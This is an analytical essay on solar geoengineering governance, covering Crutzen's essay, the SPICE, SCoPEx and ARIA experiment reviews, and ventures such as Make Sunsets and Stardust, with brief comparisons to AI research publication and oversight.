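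Keith's review had drawn almost no interest in 1992, so a serious treatment of the subject was not enough to start a debate. By 2006, both the author and the circumstances were different. Efforts to cut emissions were going badly, and several official bodies were already interested. A single case can't separate the effect of the author from that of the circumstances, but Crutzen probably made the subject respectable for academics at a time when official interest was growing anyway. If so, the debate would have been delayed by much less than the size of the surge suggests had he stayed silent.

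### Whether the taboo delayed the technology

AI Impacts goes further, arguing that suppressing research helped prevent use. Heninger describes resistance to papers, then to outdoor experiments, then to deployment, and says that stopping each stage blocked the next. Without experiments, nobody can show that the risks are small, and large countries don't act without that assurance. They hold back even though AI Impacts estimates direct costs of $1 billion to $10 billion a year and global benefits by mid-century of $1 trillion to $10 trillion. Heninger concludes that human-level AI could likewise be feasible and remain unbuilt.

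This is right only if some government wanted to use the method and held back for lack of research. The discussions of 2001 suggest a different obstacle. According to MacCracken, a powerful argument against proceeding was that a cheap way to cool the planet would remove the economic case for cutting emissions. More papers on aerosol physics would not have answered this moral hazard objection. Another possible explanation is that governments have little reason to hurry. Korzekwa isn't surprised that nobody has used solar geoengineering, because it would work within months to years and the damage from warming is not yet very great.

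Events after 2006 also count against the claim. If the shortage of papers had been the main barrier, two decades of publication should have removed it, yet no country has deployed SAI. Heninger could reasonably reply that opposition moved to outdoor experiments, but that would mean the taboo on papers was not enough by itself. The taboo very likely delayed knowledge, since researchers could have done much of the later modelling in the 1990s, but the evidence that it delayed deployment is weak.

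Matthijs Maas explains in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that it is easy to misread why states delay or abandon technologies. His examples include nuclear-powered aircraft and the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. Some governments stopped because of moral concerns or treaties, others because of cost or bureaucratic infighting. Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint has been, because unbuilt weapons leave little trace and observers assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked. With geoengineering, it is easy to make the opposite mistake and see restraint where governments had no pressing use for the technology.

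Maas also identifies features that seem to have helped countries hold back on their own: control by a single institution, public aversion, and a long development path with an uncertain payoff and no profitable uses along the way. The last of these describes SAI well. He finds these features absent or weaker in AI, where companies can sell intermediate products. Korzekwa's separate doubt is that the geoengineering taboo worked on a small research community at an early stage, whereas AI already has a large literature and many people who have built careers in the field.

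Both discuss whether anyone could stop the development of AI. A researcher who withholds a dangerous finding gives up much less, because they can keep back one attack method and go on working in the field. So if a general taboo on AI research failed, that would not show that researchers can't withhold particular results.

### Whether publication brought deployment closer

The ethicist Clive Hamilton warned in *No, we should not just 'at least do the research'* (2013) that research was creating a lobby with financial or professional reasons to press for deployment, and he pointed to private patents on methods of engineering the climate. By 2026 the field had become better organised, as a published research plan and a large summit show.

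*A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener 2026) describes 45 research activities in an order modelled on clinical trials. It comes from Reflective, an organisation that works on stratospheric aerosol injection research. Phase 0, where the field is now, uses computer models, laboratory work and existing observations. Phase 1 would release about 10 tonnes of sulphur dioxide in total, less than a millionth of what Pinatubo emitted, to observe how particles form and grow. Phase 2 would use a larger, sustained release to learn how winds carry the particles. Phase 3 would begin cooling the planet slowly, with the option to pause or reverse.

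For the same injection, some current models predict roughly twice as much cooling as others. Differences in how they represent the formation and growth of particles account for about 40% of that gap. Gruener estimates that Phase 1 could reduce the uncertainty by about a quarter, and the reduction could reach two thirds by the end of Phase 2. Even with every possible activity running in parallel, an informed decision on whether to begin cooling would take at least ten years and $370 million. Both figures assume prompt, coordinated funding and no avoidable gaps.

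The plan calls for stage gates between phases, with criteria that independent stakeholders have agreed on in advance. If the evidence didn't meet the criteria, researchers would repeat the work or stop. Gruener describes gates before Phases 2 and 3 but none before Phase 1, when researchers would first release material into the air. Crutzen requested the same basic sequence, and twenty years later the field is still at its first step.

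In October 2026 more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik for a summit on intervening in the climate. Advanced Research for Climate Emergencies (ARC), an initiative of the non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy, hosted it. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a divided field beginning to emerge "from the shadows". ARC's *The Global Risk and Stabilization Summit* lists sessions on ice sheets and ecosystems as well as the Earth's reflectivity, but solar geoengineering came up in nearly every conversation, according to *Big ambitions, bigger questions*, an account by DSG, the governance group that Talati founded.

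DSG welcomed the growing interest but noticed that some participants were pushing to move faster with fewer constraints. People from the Global South and from communities vulnerable to climate change were a small share of attendees, although ARC had offered travel funding. Researchers now publish openly on the subject, but that does not give everyone a part in deciding what the field does next. The start-up Stardust has been less open and has withheld data.

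The organisers' strategy gives some support to Hamilton's warning. Martin, Elliott and van Osdol (2026), in *The State of the ARC, Fall 2026*, hope that philanthropists who pay for early research will draw in larger donors, who would eventually push governments to "mobilize the resources and authority that deployment would require". ARC's stated aim is to give society options in case it needs them, and its work extends beyond solar geoengineering. Still, this is a plan for turning research into political support, which is close to what Hamilton feared. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, sees further pressure from states and companies that increasingly seem to want a strategic edge.

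Open debate has also strengthened the opposition. Hundreds of researchers signed a call for a non-use agreement that would end public funding for solar geoengineering research. *Precaution means non-use* (University of Amsterdam, November 2026) reported a legal study that found international law weighs against the method. According to the Research Institute for Sustainability, two Red Cross and Red Crescent specialists used their contribution to the tenth-anniversary issue to ask researchers to protect the interests of the most vulnerable. Lawrence told SRM360 that social research has accompanied the physical science since the first large funding programmes, which he considers unusual for a new technology.

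Deployment is probably closer than it was in 2006, if only because a plan like Reflective's depends on earlier research. Publication's share of the change is much harder to estimate, because governments would have had growing reasons to consider artificial cooling even if Crutzen had never written about it. Carbon dioxide emissions in 2025 were more than 25% above their 2006 level, and the United Nations now accepts that the world will miss its goal of limiting warming to 1.5 °C.

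### Time to respond

Open debate was a workable response to Crutzen's essay because his readers couldn't quickly act on it. He had published the material, the amount, the best place to release it and an estimate of the price. But even a reckless government that skipped most of Reflective's research would need years to build the equipment. British researchers were still in time when they drafted the Oxford Principles three years after the essay appeared.

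The case for open publication carries over to AI only when there is a similar delay between reading a finding and using it. A paper showing that a very expensive model can carry out a new kind of cyberattack may give defenders time, provided that attackers can't get a similar model. But readers can use a working jailbreak for a public chatbot immediately. Developers who release AI models in stages are trying to create some of this delay.

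## Outdoor experiments that went through independent review

Getting from a geoengineering paper to a working programme takes years, which also gives outsiders time to examine an experiment before it happens. Three projects have asked an independent panel to do this: SPICE in Britain, SCoPEx at Harvard, and a programme from the British research agency ARIA, which announced its research teams in 2025. All three proposed tests far too small to affect the climate. The SPICE and SCoPEx teams abandoned their tests before releasing anything, and one of ARIA's five experiments has gone ahead.

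### SPICE and its stage gate

Scientists on the Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE) project wanted to know whether a balloon could hold up a pipe about 20 km long, through which a ship would pump reflective particles into the stratosphere. They planned to start with a model one twentieth of the size. A balloon would lift a hose 1 km above a deserted field to spray 150 litres of water, or about two bathfuls. Matthew Watson, the Earth scientist who led the project, explained in *Testbed news* (2012), on his blog The Reluctant Geoengineer, that the team would learn how the balloon and its tether moved and use this to improve its computer models.

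The main funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), would pay for the test only if the team passed a stage gate. Slides published by the US National Academies list the five members of the panel: an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, a member of a civil society group and two social scientists. Stelzer (2020), in *Responsible Innovation and Climate Engineering. A Step Back to Technology Assessment*, quotes the criteria, which in shortened form were:

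1. The test was safe, and the team had identified the main risks and reduced them to an acceptable level.
2. The test complied with the relevant regulations.
3. The team would explain the nature and purpose of SPICE clearly enough to support a balanced discussion.
4. The team had described future uses and their effects, and had a way to review these as new information arrived.
5. The team had ways to find out what the public and other interested groups thought of those uses and effects.

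The panel met in June 2011 and decided that the team had met the first two criteria but needed to do more on the other three. It asked for a communications plan, a review of the risks and uncertainties of solar geoengineering in general, and wider discussion with interested groups. In September, with this work unfinished, the team announced that the balloon would fly within months. About fifty organisations then signed a letter demanding that the government cancel the project. EPSRC consulted Phil Macnaghten, who chaired the panel, and postponed the test so that the team could finish the work the panel had asked for.

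The order of events doesn't support Stelzer's claim that the extra consultation caused the letter. The letter came after a press release and before most of the consultation. Nearly all the participants in public workshops on SPICE were willing to let the test go ahead. The case is therefore weak evidence that consulting people creates opposition, and somewhat better evidence that announcing a test before consulting them does. Stilgoe (2015), in *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation*, reports that the team at first thought its public was the people who lived near the balloon, and realised only during the controversy that many others considered themselves affected.

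The project also had a conflict of interest. Before SPICE existed, Hugh Hunt and Peter Davidson had applied for a patent on equipment for carrying particles into the stratosphere by balloon. Hunt, a Cambridge engineer, was on the SPICE team, and Davidson, a consultant, had been a mentor at the workshop where scientists devised the project. Cressey reports in *Canceled* that Davidson said he had warned EPSRC he might have some intellectual property and had stayed out of the workshop's discussions of SPICE. But Tim Kruger, another mentor, who co-wrote the Oxford Principles, had not known about the application. Watson's team, whose members had agreed not to profit from the results, learned the details only a year into the project.

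Nobody accused Hunt or Davidson of misconduct. Hunt said that engineers normally protect their inventions and that any income would go to climate charities. The patent still caused trouble because it gave opponents a reason to say that somebody stood to gain. None of the panel's five criteria covered financial interests, which the funders left to their ordinary disclosure rules, so the team could have passed the stage gate without disclosing the conflict.

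In May 2012 the team cancelled the test, and the people involved gave different reasons. Watson mentioned the patent and the lack of any international agreement on such experiments. He thought the test was premature, though he said many colleagues would disagree. Hunt blamed the funder, telling Physics World that "we've had enough of waiting" (*Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled*). The University of Durham's *Governing science and technology responsibly* attributes the cancellation to the framework for responsible innovation that Macnaghten, then at Durham, had helped develop. Durham had an interest in this explanation because it wrote the document to show that its research had influenced public life.

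Another of Watson's reasons helps reconcile these accounts. The team needed the test results for models that it had to finish before the grant ended. The results would become less useful the later they arrived, so a long postponement was in practice a cancellation. The panel set reasonable conditions for the test and never refused permission, but meeting those conditions would have taken longer than the project could wait.

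### SCoPEx and the flight from Kiruna

Harvard professors David Keith and Frank Keutsch developed the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx. A balloon with propellers would carry about 600 kg of equipment to a height of 20 km and release a small plume of calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk (100 grams, according to Stelzer). It would then fly back through the plume to measure how the particles had spread. Unlike SPICE, which would have sprayed only water in the lower atmosphere, SCoPEx would have put a possible cooling material into the stratosphere.

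In 2019 Harvard appointed an independent committee to advise its vice provost for research on whether the experiment should proceed. The members had no earlier committee to copy, so they wrote their own procedure, which included public consultation and reviews of the project's finances, legal position, engineering safety and scientific merit. The financial review looked for conflicts of interest, which the SPICE panel's criteria had left out.

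The team first planned to test the balloon's steering, power and communications on a flight in June 2021 from a space centre near Kiruna, in the far north of Sweden. The balloon would carry no particles and no device for releasing them. The Keutsch Group pointed out that more than 300 balloons had flown in the stratosphere in 2019 alone. It asked the committee to decide by mid-February and promised not to fly without the committee's approval.

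Sweden was chosen late, after an American balloon company pulled out and the pandemic left no other American operator able to launch in early summer and bring the equipment down on land. The committee had been designed for an experiment in the United States, according to Talati, who served on it and later co-chaired it. The Swedish Space Corporation studied past winds and predicted that the balloon would come down where almost nobody lived. This was a sensible way to protect people from falling equipment, but it couldn't identify who might object to the project. Kiruna lies in the homeland of the Saami, an Indigenous people of northern Europe, and the Saami Council opposed the flight.

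The committee recommended suspending equipment flights in Sweden until it could make a final recommendation based on public consultation there, including with Indigenous people, and the team agreed. Since the balloon would have released nothing, the dispute must have been about what the flight might lead to or how the team had arranged it. A safety reviewer would probably see an equipment test as the least worrying part of the project, but for someone who opposes the whole project, it is the first step they can see and try to stop.

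The consultation never took place. Shaw and Stock, two Harvard vice provosts, write in *An Update on SCoPEx* that the team told the committee in August 2023 that it had suspended work on the experiment. In March 2024 Keutsch announced that he was no longer pursuing it, and the committee dissolved without having recommended for or against the main experiment. Sikina Jinnah, the committee's other co-chair, and some of the other members would have wanted better plans for consulting the public before recommending it, according to UC Santa Cruz, where she teaches.

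### What the Harvard committee would change

Members of the committee have since been frank about its problems. The main one was that Keith's group had been developing the experiment for several years before Harvard appointed anyone to review it. In Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee*, a former chair writes that some outsiders accused Harvard of creating the committee to justify a decision it had already made. The members could not change choices the team had made before they arrived. They also struggled with the researchers over who should do what. For example, it was unclear which group should lead the public consultation.

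The committee's final report recommends starting consultation as early as possible and including social scientists in the research team while it is still designing the experiment. It also recommends that researchers ask communities what concerns them instead of guessing, and be ready to change their plans in response. The former chair adds that a team needs people with the time and training to act on a committee's advice.

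These changes would help a single project, but the members also concluded that reviewing projects one at a time doesn't work well. In *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?*, Jinnah, Talati and colleagues (2024) argue that having standard rules or a central body in place before anyone proposes an experiment would reduce the tensions they encountered. A standing body would also be harder to dismiss as a creation of the project it reviews. The Harvard committee had to invent its procedure while a research team waited for the result, and then apply it in a country it hadn't planned for.

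### ARIA's programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, is spending £56.8 million on 22 teams through its Exploring Climate Cooling programme. Most of the teams work on computer models, laboratory studies, natural processes or governance, but five plan outdoor experiments. ARIA published its conditions for these experiments before any began. Their effects must disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible, and they may not release anything toxic. Before an experiment starts, ARIA must publish independent assessments of its environmental effects and legality. If consultation is inadequate or local support is too weak, ARIA puts the experiment on hold.

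ARIA also appointed an oversight committee that includes people with experience of the earlier cases. Jack Stilgoe worked on the framework that the SPICE panel used, and Shuchi Talati co-chaired the Harvard committee. The members ask four questions about each proposal:

- Is the scientific value high enough to justify going outdoors?
- Does the design reduce the risks sufficiently?
- Has the team consulted local people and other interested groups properly, and let them help design the experiment?
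- Has anyone thought enough about the wider effects on society?

Every team has also signed a legal pledge to publish its experimental data and let anyone use its patents for research without paying. The pledge doesn't prevent a patent dispute like the one over SPICE, but it makes a hidden commercial plan much harder to carry out.

Under ARIA's *Programme oversight and governance* (April 2025 version), the committee can refuse an experiment "at the first time of asking", and the team must then revise its plans and apply again. If the committee is still dissatisfied, it can only recommend against funding, and ARIA's leadership decides. In May 2025, the members wrote in *A note on the announcement of Exploring Climate Cooling R&D Creators* that they had no power to prevent or withdraw funding, and that "we do not exist to legitimise this programme".

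ARIA chose the committee's members and pays them. The rate was £575 a day when the committee was set up, and it doesn't depend on what they recommend. Their main protection is the right to disagree in public. Before an experiment begins, ARIA publishes the committee's letter and the chief executive's reply, which has to explain any departure from the advice.

The first pair of letters concerned a plan to thicken sea ice in Arctic Canada. In winter, researchers pump seawater onto the ice, where it freezes, and in summer they check whether the thicker ice melts more slowly. On 9 December 2025, ARIA's Oversight Committee (2025) recommended funding the plan if ARIA confirmed that the tests were legal and respected Indigenous rights, and if the teams kept working with local communities. The committee also wanted ARIA to seek consent from two larger organisations, the Inuit Circumpolar Council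 and Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami, and to consider postponing the tests if it didn't get that consent in time.

The members explained why local consent might not be enough for such small tests. One of the groups involved aims to "prove and scale" ways of preserving sea ice, and another wants methods ready for large-scale use within five to ten years. If the work succeeded, it could affect Inuit far from the test sites. They therefore considered the researchers' long-term goals as well as their plans for that winter.

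Ilan Gur, ARIA's chief executive, approved the tests nine days later. In ARIA's *Re-thickening Arctic Sea Ice (RASi) outdoor experiment series* (2025), he wrote that he was satisfied that the two host communities had consented. He told his staff to try hard to consult the larger organisations before the tests started, but treated those organisations' consent as something to build over time. The tests began in January. Both letters are public, so anyone can see that the committee raised the possibility of waiting and that Gur did not adopt it. AI developers could easily publish their outside reviewers' advice in the same way.

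In April, Symes (2026) reported in *Exploring Climate Cooling* that three of the other four experiments were still in the first stage of planning. One of those three has since moved on to consulting communities near possible sites. The table shows the experiments' status in late 2026, according to ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling*.

| Experiment | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Thickening sea ice, Canada | Seawater pumped over 0.1 square km of ice, rising to as much as 1 square km if communities support it | First year of tests complete |
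| Marine cloud brightening, Great Barrier Reef | Seawater spray | No tests yet with ARIA's money; the team is building on sites and local relationships from earlier work |
| Charging fog, Britain | A weak electric charge in a patch of fog the size of a tennis court; no material released | Three possible sites; monitoring at two in winter 2026–27; tests the following winter if approved |
| Marine cloud brightening, Britain | Bursts of seawater spray lasting 5 to 10 minutes | Early planning; no tests before 2028, and only with further funding |
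| Mineral dusts in the stratosphere, Britain or elsewhere | Milligrams of dust in a container that a glider brings back to the ground; nothing released | Early planning |

The one experiment under way is an easier case than SPICE or SCoPEx. It takes place on the ice, and the committee has described ice thickening as separate from solar radiation modification. The researchers had also worked in Cambridge Bay, one of the two communities, before ARIA funded them. ARIA has not yet used its procedure on a test in the stratosphere. The team planning one will keep its dust in a container, but the Swedish flight was called off even though it would have released nothing.

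### Three cases with no refusals

None of the three panels rejected an experiment. The SPICE panel asked for more work, the Harvard committee never reached a decision on the main experiment, and ARIA's committee gave conditional approval. So nobody knows whether researchers or funders would obey a clear refusal. ARIA's chief executive could legally overrule one, though this would do some harm to the programme's reputation.

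It is also hard to say how much the reviews contributed to the two cancellations. SPICE also faced a patent dispute, and environmental groups might have stopped the test even without a panel. The Harvard team suspended work more than two years after the Swedish dispute, for what UC Santa Cruz describes as a variety of reasons. ARIA's published conditions may have helped the sea-ice tests go ahead, but the earlier work in Cambridge Bay or the choice of a less contentious method may also have helped.

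The cases do establish some narrower points. Reviewers can be satisfied that a test is safe and still have good reasons not to approve it, as happened with SPICE. A flight that releases nothing can meet determined opposition. A review that begins after researchers have chosen their design and announced a date can do little to change either. One clear example of each shows that it can happen, but not how often. *Taking it outside* (Low, Baum and Sovacool, 2022) covers a wider range of cases, examining social opposition to 21 early experiments in climate intervention, including carbon dioxide removal.

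All three panels also depended on an institution that could stop the work. EPSRC and ARIA could withhold money, and Harvard had authority over its own staff. Hunt said the SPICE team couldn't spend the funder's money on something the funder had told it not to do. A stage gate would carry over to AI research only if someone had similar power to stop the work. An AI laboratory that pays for its own experiments and runs them on its own computers doesn't need an outside funder's permission, so a panel would need some other source of authority, such as a law or a contract.

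### Whether harmless tests need review

Many geoengineering researchers want to exempt tests below a certain size from special review. The Royal Society suggested such a minimum in 2009. David Keith and the lawyer Edward Parson later proposed two limits. Experiments below the lower limit could go ahead, and nobody could carry out experiments above the upper limit, where the effects on the environment become detectable. The climate scientist Alan Robock instead wanted extra scrutiny for any experiment outside the laboratory. Participants in an initiative that the Royal Society set up to discuss the rules couldn't agree on where to put a limit, or whether to have one.

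The argument for an exemption is that review can prevent people from learning things they need to know. Stelzer thinks the SPICE process set research back, and would rather have experts assess the ethical and social questions while the technology is at an early stage. He is wary of wide participation because people may not agree on what problem they are trying to solve, more powerful groups tend to define it for everyone else, and some of the people affected may be hard to identify or reach. Knowledge has been lost, since nobody made the measurements that SCoPEx was designed for, and the behaviour of particles after release is still one of the main sources of disagreement between models.

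Critics answer that physical risk was never the main issue. The climate scientist Raymond Pierrehumbert called field experiments "a dangerous step on the way to deployment" and doubted that anyone would learn much from them. Keith said before the SPICE dispute that a test with a trivial effect on the environment could still have "non-trivial implications", and that a few years of debate would be healthier than rushing ahead. He later criticised SPICE because it aimed to make stratospheric injection a little cheaper, and he thought cost was the one problem the method didn't have. He therefore objected to a test with almost no physical effect, although he was one of the scientists who proposed an exemption for small tests.

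Stilgoe takes the critics' argument further and doubts that anyone can separate research from deployment. The climate's natural variation would hide the effects of a small intervention. Robock and his colleagues concluded that a full test would require full deployment. Other researchers think they could detect the effects at a smaller scale by varying the intervention carefully, but they would still have no second Earth for comparison. Stilgoe also thinks research changes what people expect. The climate scientist Ken Caldeira used computer models to try to show that geoengineering was a bad idea, and was surprised when it seemed to work well. Stilgoe asks whether such modelling should have public oversight too.

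He is right that the last stages of testing would be hard to distinguish from use, but that doesn't make a balloon carrying 150 litres of water part of a deployment programme. Applying the argument to every step also doesn't help anyone decide which steps to review. The objection goes too far if it extends to computer models, because governments would then have to judge deployment proposals with less evidence about their effects.

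Stilgoe's comparison with genetically modified crops is more useful. Researchers in France carried out thousands of field trials in the decade before 1996 with little public interest. Over the next ten years, activists began to destroy the trials in a dispute more about the future of farming than the dangers of a particular crop. Trials that had seemed routine became controversial because people had started to see them as part of something larger, so a fixed size limit would not have predicted the controversy.

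In *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?*, O'Loughlin and Visioni (2025) offer four considerations instead of a limit: scientific rigour, safety, usefulness and transparency. They don't combine these into a formula, and they expect researchers and funders to revise their judgements as models improve and political circumstances change. They think small experiments are mainly useful for improving parts of climate models and revealing further uncertainties.

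The test of usefulness explains Keith's different attitudes to the two cancelled projects. SCoPEx would have measured how particles behave in the stratosphere, which modellers need to know, whereas SPICE would have measured how a hose moves. SCoPEx's Swedish flight would probably have passed on all four considerations. It was safe, the team had explained it publicly in some detail, and the experiment couldn't proceed without it. The four considerations help researchers decide which experiments to propose, but they leave out whether the people affected agree. Two of the SPICE panel's criteria touched on this, and ARIA's committee asks about it directly.

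The critics have the better explanation of what went wrong. SPICE and the Swedish flight were stopped for reasons other than physical danger, so an exemption for harmless tests would not have saved them. Under an exemption, the environmental groups and the Saami Council could have objected just as strongly, but no panel would have considered their objections. Researchers have a stronger complaint about reviews that start late, change partway through or have no clear end. A funder could address much of this by publishing its criteria before anyone applies and starting consultation before a team chooses a site, as ARIA does, and by agreeing on a date for the decision.

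A size limit would be even less useful for AI research, because the danger of an attack method depends on who obtains it, not on the size of the test. Reviewers would have to assess how well the researchers contain the experiment and what they plan to publish.

Review can also discourage other researchers from seeking it. A lead investigator on SCoPEx said of the cancelled Swedish flight that "if we do this again, we won't be open in the same way". The committee's former chair fears that others will also decide to be less open, especially since elected officials in Alameda, California, ended a test of sea-salt spray in 2024. Talati notes that experiments visible to the public have met strong opposition while similar efforts advance in less visible settings. As long as review is voluntary, teams that accept it take on burdens that others avoid. This is another reason to prefer the shared rules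 that Jinnah and colleagues recommend, provided that the rules apply to companies as well as universities.

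## Experiments and companies that went ahead without wide consent

The kind of review that Harvard and ARIA set up is voluntary. Four groups went ahead, or prepared to, after consulting few outsiders: a businessman who fertilised the ocean with iron, a start-up that sells balloon launches, a university team that sprayed sea salt from a ship in California, and Stardust Solutions, the best-funded company in solar geoengineering. Some hid what they were doing, while the balloon start-up advertised it.

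### Iron off Haida Gwaii

In the summer of 2012, Russ George, an American businessman, led a project in which a boat spread about 100 tons of iron sulphate over the Pacific near Haida Gwaii, a group of islands off British Columbia. Iron feeds algae, which take in carbon dioxide as they grow, so the project was meant to remove carbon, not reflect sunlight. The University of Chicago's *How One Company Wants to Make Geoengineering Profitable* calls it a unilateral decision and the largest known geoengineering experiment at the time.

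George had the consent of one community, the Haida village of Old Massett. The village had voted to lend the project about 2.5 million Canadian dollars after hearing that the algae would feed salmon and that sales of carbon credits would repay the loan. Most other people learned of the release from *The Guardian* that October. The company behind the project said federal officials had known of the plan. Canada's environment minister replied that his department had never approved it, and investigators searched the company's offices the following year.

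The village's vote has the same weakness that ARIA's committee saw in relying on two Arctic host communities, because the effects and ambitions went well beyond the people who agreed. In 2013 governments drew up rules that would allow research on ocean fertilisation but not its sale. According to DW's *Why scientists warn of privately funded geoengineering* (2026), several American start-ups had planned to sell credits before then. Few countries have ratified the rules, but the rules are right to target sales, because George's project depended on selling credits to repay its lenders.

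### Balloons for sale

Make Sunsets, an American start-up, releases weather balloons filled with sulphur dioxide, which burst high in the air. It sells solar geoengineering credits based on the claim that each gram of the gas offsets the warming from a ton of carbon dioxide for a year. Green Prophet's *Make Sunsets is launching geo-engineered cooling credits with VC money* names Luke Iseman as the founder. Iseman launched the first balloons from Mexico in 2022 without asking the government, and the public found out that December, when he described the launches to MIT Technology Review. The balloons carried no instruments, so he couldn't show that the gas had reached the stratosphere.

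In January 2023 Mexico's environment ministry announced that it would ban solar geoengineering experiments. It complained that the company had launched two balloons without notice or consent from the government or nearby communities. The ban would apply to everyone, so a careful Mexican research team would lose its chance to work outdoors because of launches it had no part in.

The company carried on in the United States. According to the review *Solar Geoengineering in 2025*, the US Environmental Protection Agency formally requested information from it under the Clean Air Act. The company answered that it had released about 0.1 tons of sulphur dioxide in total, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*. The launches continued despite the inquiry until at least February 2026, by which time the company reported 213 balloons on its website.

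A tenth of a ton is far too little to change the temperature, but it is about a thousand times what Harvard's SCoPEx team planned to release. That team wanted to measure its plume, whereas Make Sunsets sells the release itself.

Make Sunsets also shows that openness is not enough to earn trust. It publicises its launches and sells them under the slogan "Make Earth Cool Again". Researchers and environmentalists largely oppose it anyway, saying it discredits more responsible work. *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) reported in December that the company had 13 months of cash left, so it may run out of money before any regulator stops its launches.

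### Sea salt at Alameda

Researchers at the University of Washington had worked for years on marine cloud brightening. Fortune (2020) described boat-mounted nozzles that would spray trillions of seawater particles hundreds of feet into the air, and cited models in which spraying 20% of the world's clouds cooled the planet by two or three degrees. In April 2024 the team began testing a sprayer on the deck of the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier that is now a museum in Alameda, California. They wanted to measure how the salt particles spread, and used too little spray to alter any clouds.

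The museum had agreed to the test, but city officials learned of it from *The New York Times*. The newspaper reported that the organisers had kept the details private because they feared critics would try to stop them. The city told the team to stop and hired consultants, who found no measurable risk to residents' health. In June the council still voted unanimously against letting the test resume.

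As with SPICE, a finding that the test was safe didn't settle the matter. The consultants' report couldn't change the fact that the council had been asked to approve a test that had already begun. The councillors also didn't know the researchers' longer-term plans. In 2025 E&E News, an American environmental news service, obtained documents showing that the team had been planning a much larger test, over an area of ocean bigger than Puerto Rico. People who learn about such a plan from a reporter will reasonably wonder what else they haven't been told, even though planning a later study is normal in science and the larger test would have needed its own funding and permits.

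The Harvard team had to call off its Swedish flight after giving months of notice. The Washington team's test was also stopped, even though the team gave the city no notice, so researchers can't conclude from the Swedish case that keeping quiet would have worked better. The lack of notice also gave opponents a fair complaint about the researchers' conduct as well as their subject, which the Harvard team's openness had not done.

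### What Stardust kept to itself

Three physicists, Yanai Yedvab, Amyad Spector and Eli Waxman, founded Stardust in early 2023. Yedvab and Spector had previously done nuclear research for the Israeli government. The company is registered in Delaware and has its headquarters outside Tel Aviv. In October 2025 it announced $60 million from investors led by Lowercarbon Capital, a climate venture firm, bringing its total to $75 million. According to Legal Planet's *Should Private Firms Be Involved in Cooling the Planet?* (2025), Stardust plans to patent a new reflective particle and sell the technology to governments, which would decide whether to use it.

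The company's existence was public. Michigan Public (2024) named its first investors in April 2024, and that September Yedvab gave a talk to scientists at a US government laboratory. But Stardust kept quiet about the particle and much of its work. Scientists who wanted details generally had to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Daniele Visioni, a climate scientist at Cornell University, refused to sign and couldn't get answers to many of his questions.

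For *The Strange and Totally Real Plan to Blot Out the Sun*, a Politico Magazine investigation, Mathiesen and Hiar (2025) obtained a presentation that Stardust had shown investors in 2023. In it, the company planned a "gradual temperature reduction demonstration" for 2027 and full deployment from 2035, with revenue of $1.5 billion a year. Yedvab confirmed that the presentation was genuine but said the company's thinking had since become more nuanced. The slides also included photographs of a light aircraft trailing a white plume low over a runway, as proof that the company had already tried "test particles" outdoors. Stardust had never told the public about these flights. An Israeli professor of public policy thought the flights were legal if the substance wasn't a pollutant, and saw that as a gap in the law.

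Stardust later told SRM360 that it had only been checking its measuring equipment, according to *Stardust*, an entry in SRM360's tracker of outdoor experiments. The company said the flights did not count as a geoengineering experiment because they used commercial materials, such as the white smoke from air shows. SRM360 listed them anyway because they seemed intended to bring deployment closer. If the company's account is right, it could have announced the flights with almost no downside.

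Stardust also hired the law firm Holland & Knight in the first quarter of 2025 to lobby in Washington, but the firm disclosed the work only after reporters asked about it. By then, the bill was $260,000. The firm attributed the delay to a clerical error (Hiar and Mathiesen, 2025, *Geoengineering startup has been secretly lobbying Congress for months*). The error may have been entirely the law firm's, but Stardust had told outsiders so little that few were inclined to assume so.

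### A code that the company wrote for itself

In 2024, Stardust asked Janos Pasztor, a former senior climate official at the United Nations, for advice. He agreed on condition that he could publish his report, and gave his $27,000 fee to charity. Pasztor recommended "maximum transparency", a public moratorium on deployment until there was enough research, and eventually giving up private control of the technology. The company accepted nearly all of this in discussion. They seriously disagreed only about whether the company should announce small tests before carrying them out.

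Stardust took longer to act on the advice. It had drafted a voluntary code of conduct with Pasztor, but the code was still unpublished when he left in the summer of 2025. In April 2026 the company released a longer set of guiding principles, which it described as a voluntary code, and a 14-page paper on safety. According to Hiar (2026), in *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules*, the paper calls for materials that are safe for people and the environment, systems that operators can scale up or down, and precise monitoring.

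Experts who responded in SRM360's *Stardust Publishes New Details on Its Climate Cooling Plans* mostly did not object to the wording of the company's principles. Talati objected that nobody outside the company could verify that it was following them. Pasztor wanted to know how it was carrying out each one, and said that without those details the exercise was "more PR than real transparency". Marianna Linz, head of research at Reflective, the organisation behind the phased research plan, found many of the principles reasonable but said the company was clearly violating them by sharing nothing specific about its work.

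A voluntary code can still be useful, because critics can hold a company to it, as Linz did. But Stardust can rewrite its code at any time. ARIA's oversight committee can't block an experiment either, but it can publish its disagreement, and Stardust has no outside body in that role.

### The flights planned for 2026

When Stardust announced the $60 million, it said it might begin "outdoor contained experiments" as soon as April 2026. *Global cooling startup raises $60M to test sun-reflecting technology* (Hiar and Mathiesen, 2025) describes a modified plane that would fly at about 18 km, suck in stratospheric air and expose the particles to it inside the aircraft, so that none would need to escape. In the March before the announcement, Yedvab had promised Undark (2025) that the company would publish information about any such tests.

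The flights very probably did not take place on that schedule. Yedvab told DW in February 2026 that there would be no outdoor testing for now. According to SRM360's tracker, which cites later reports, the company has no current plans for any. Later in the year, Paddison reported for CNN in *This company says it can help cool the planet* that Stardust had so far tested only in the laboratory and hoped to start outdoor tests "in the next few years", under government supervision. The claim that it had tested only in the laboratory is consistent with the earlier flights only if one accepts the company's view that they were equipment checks.

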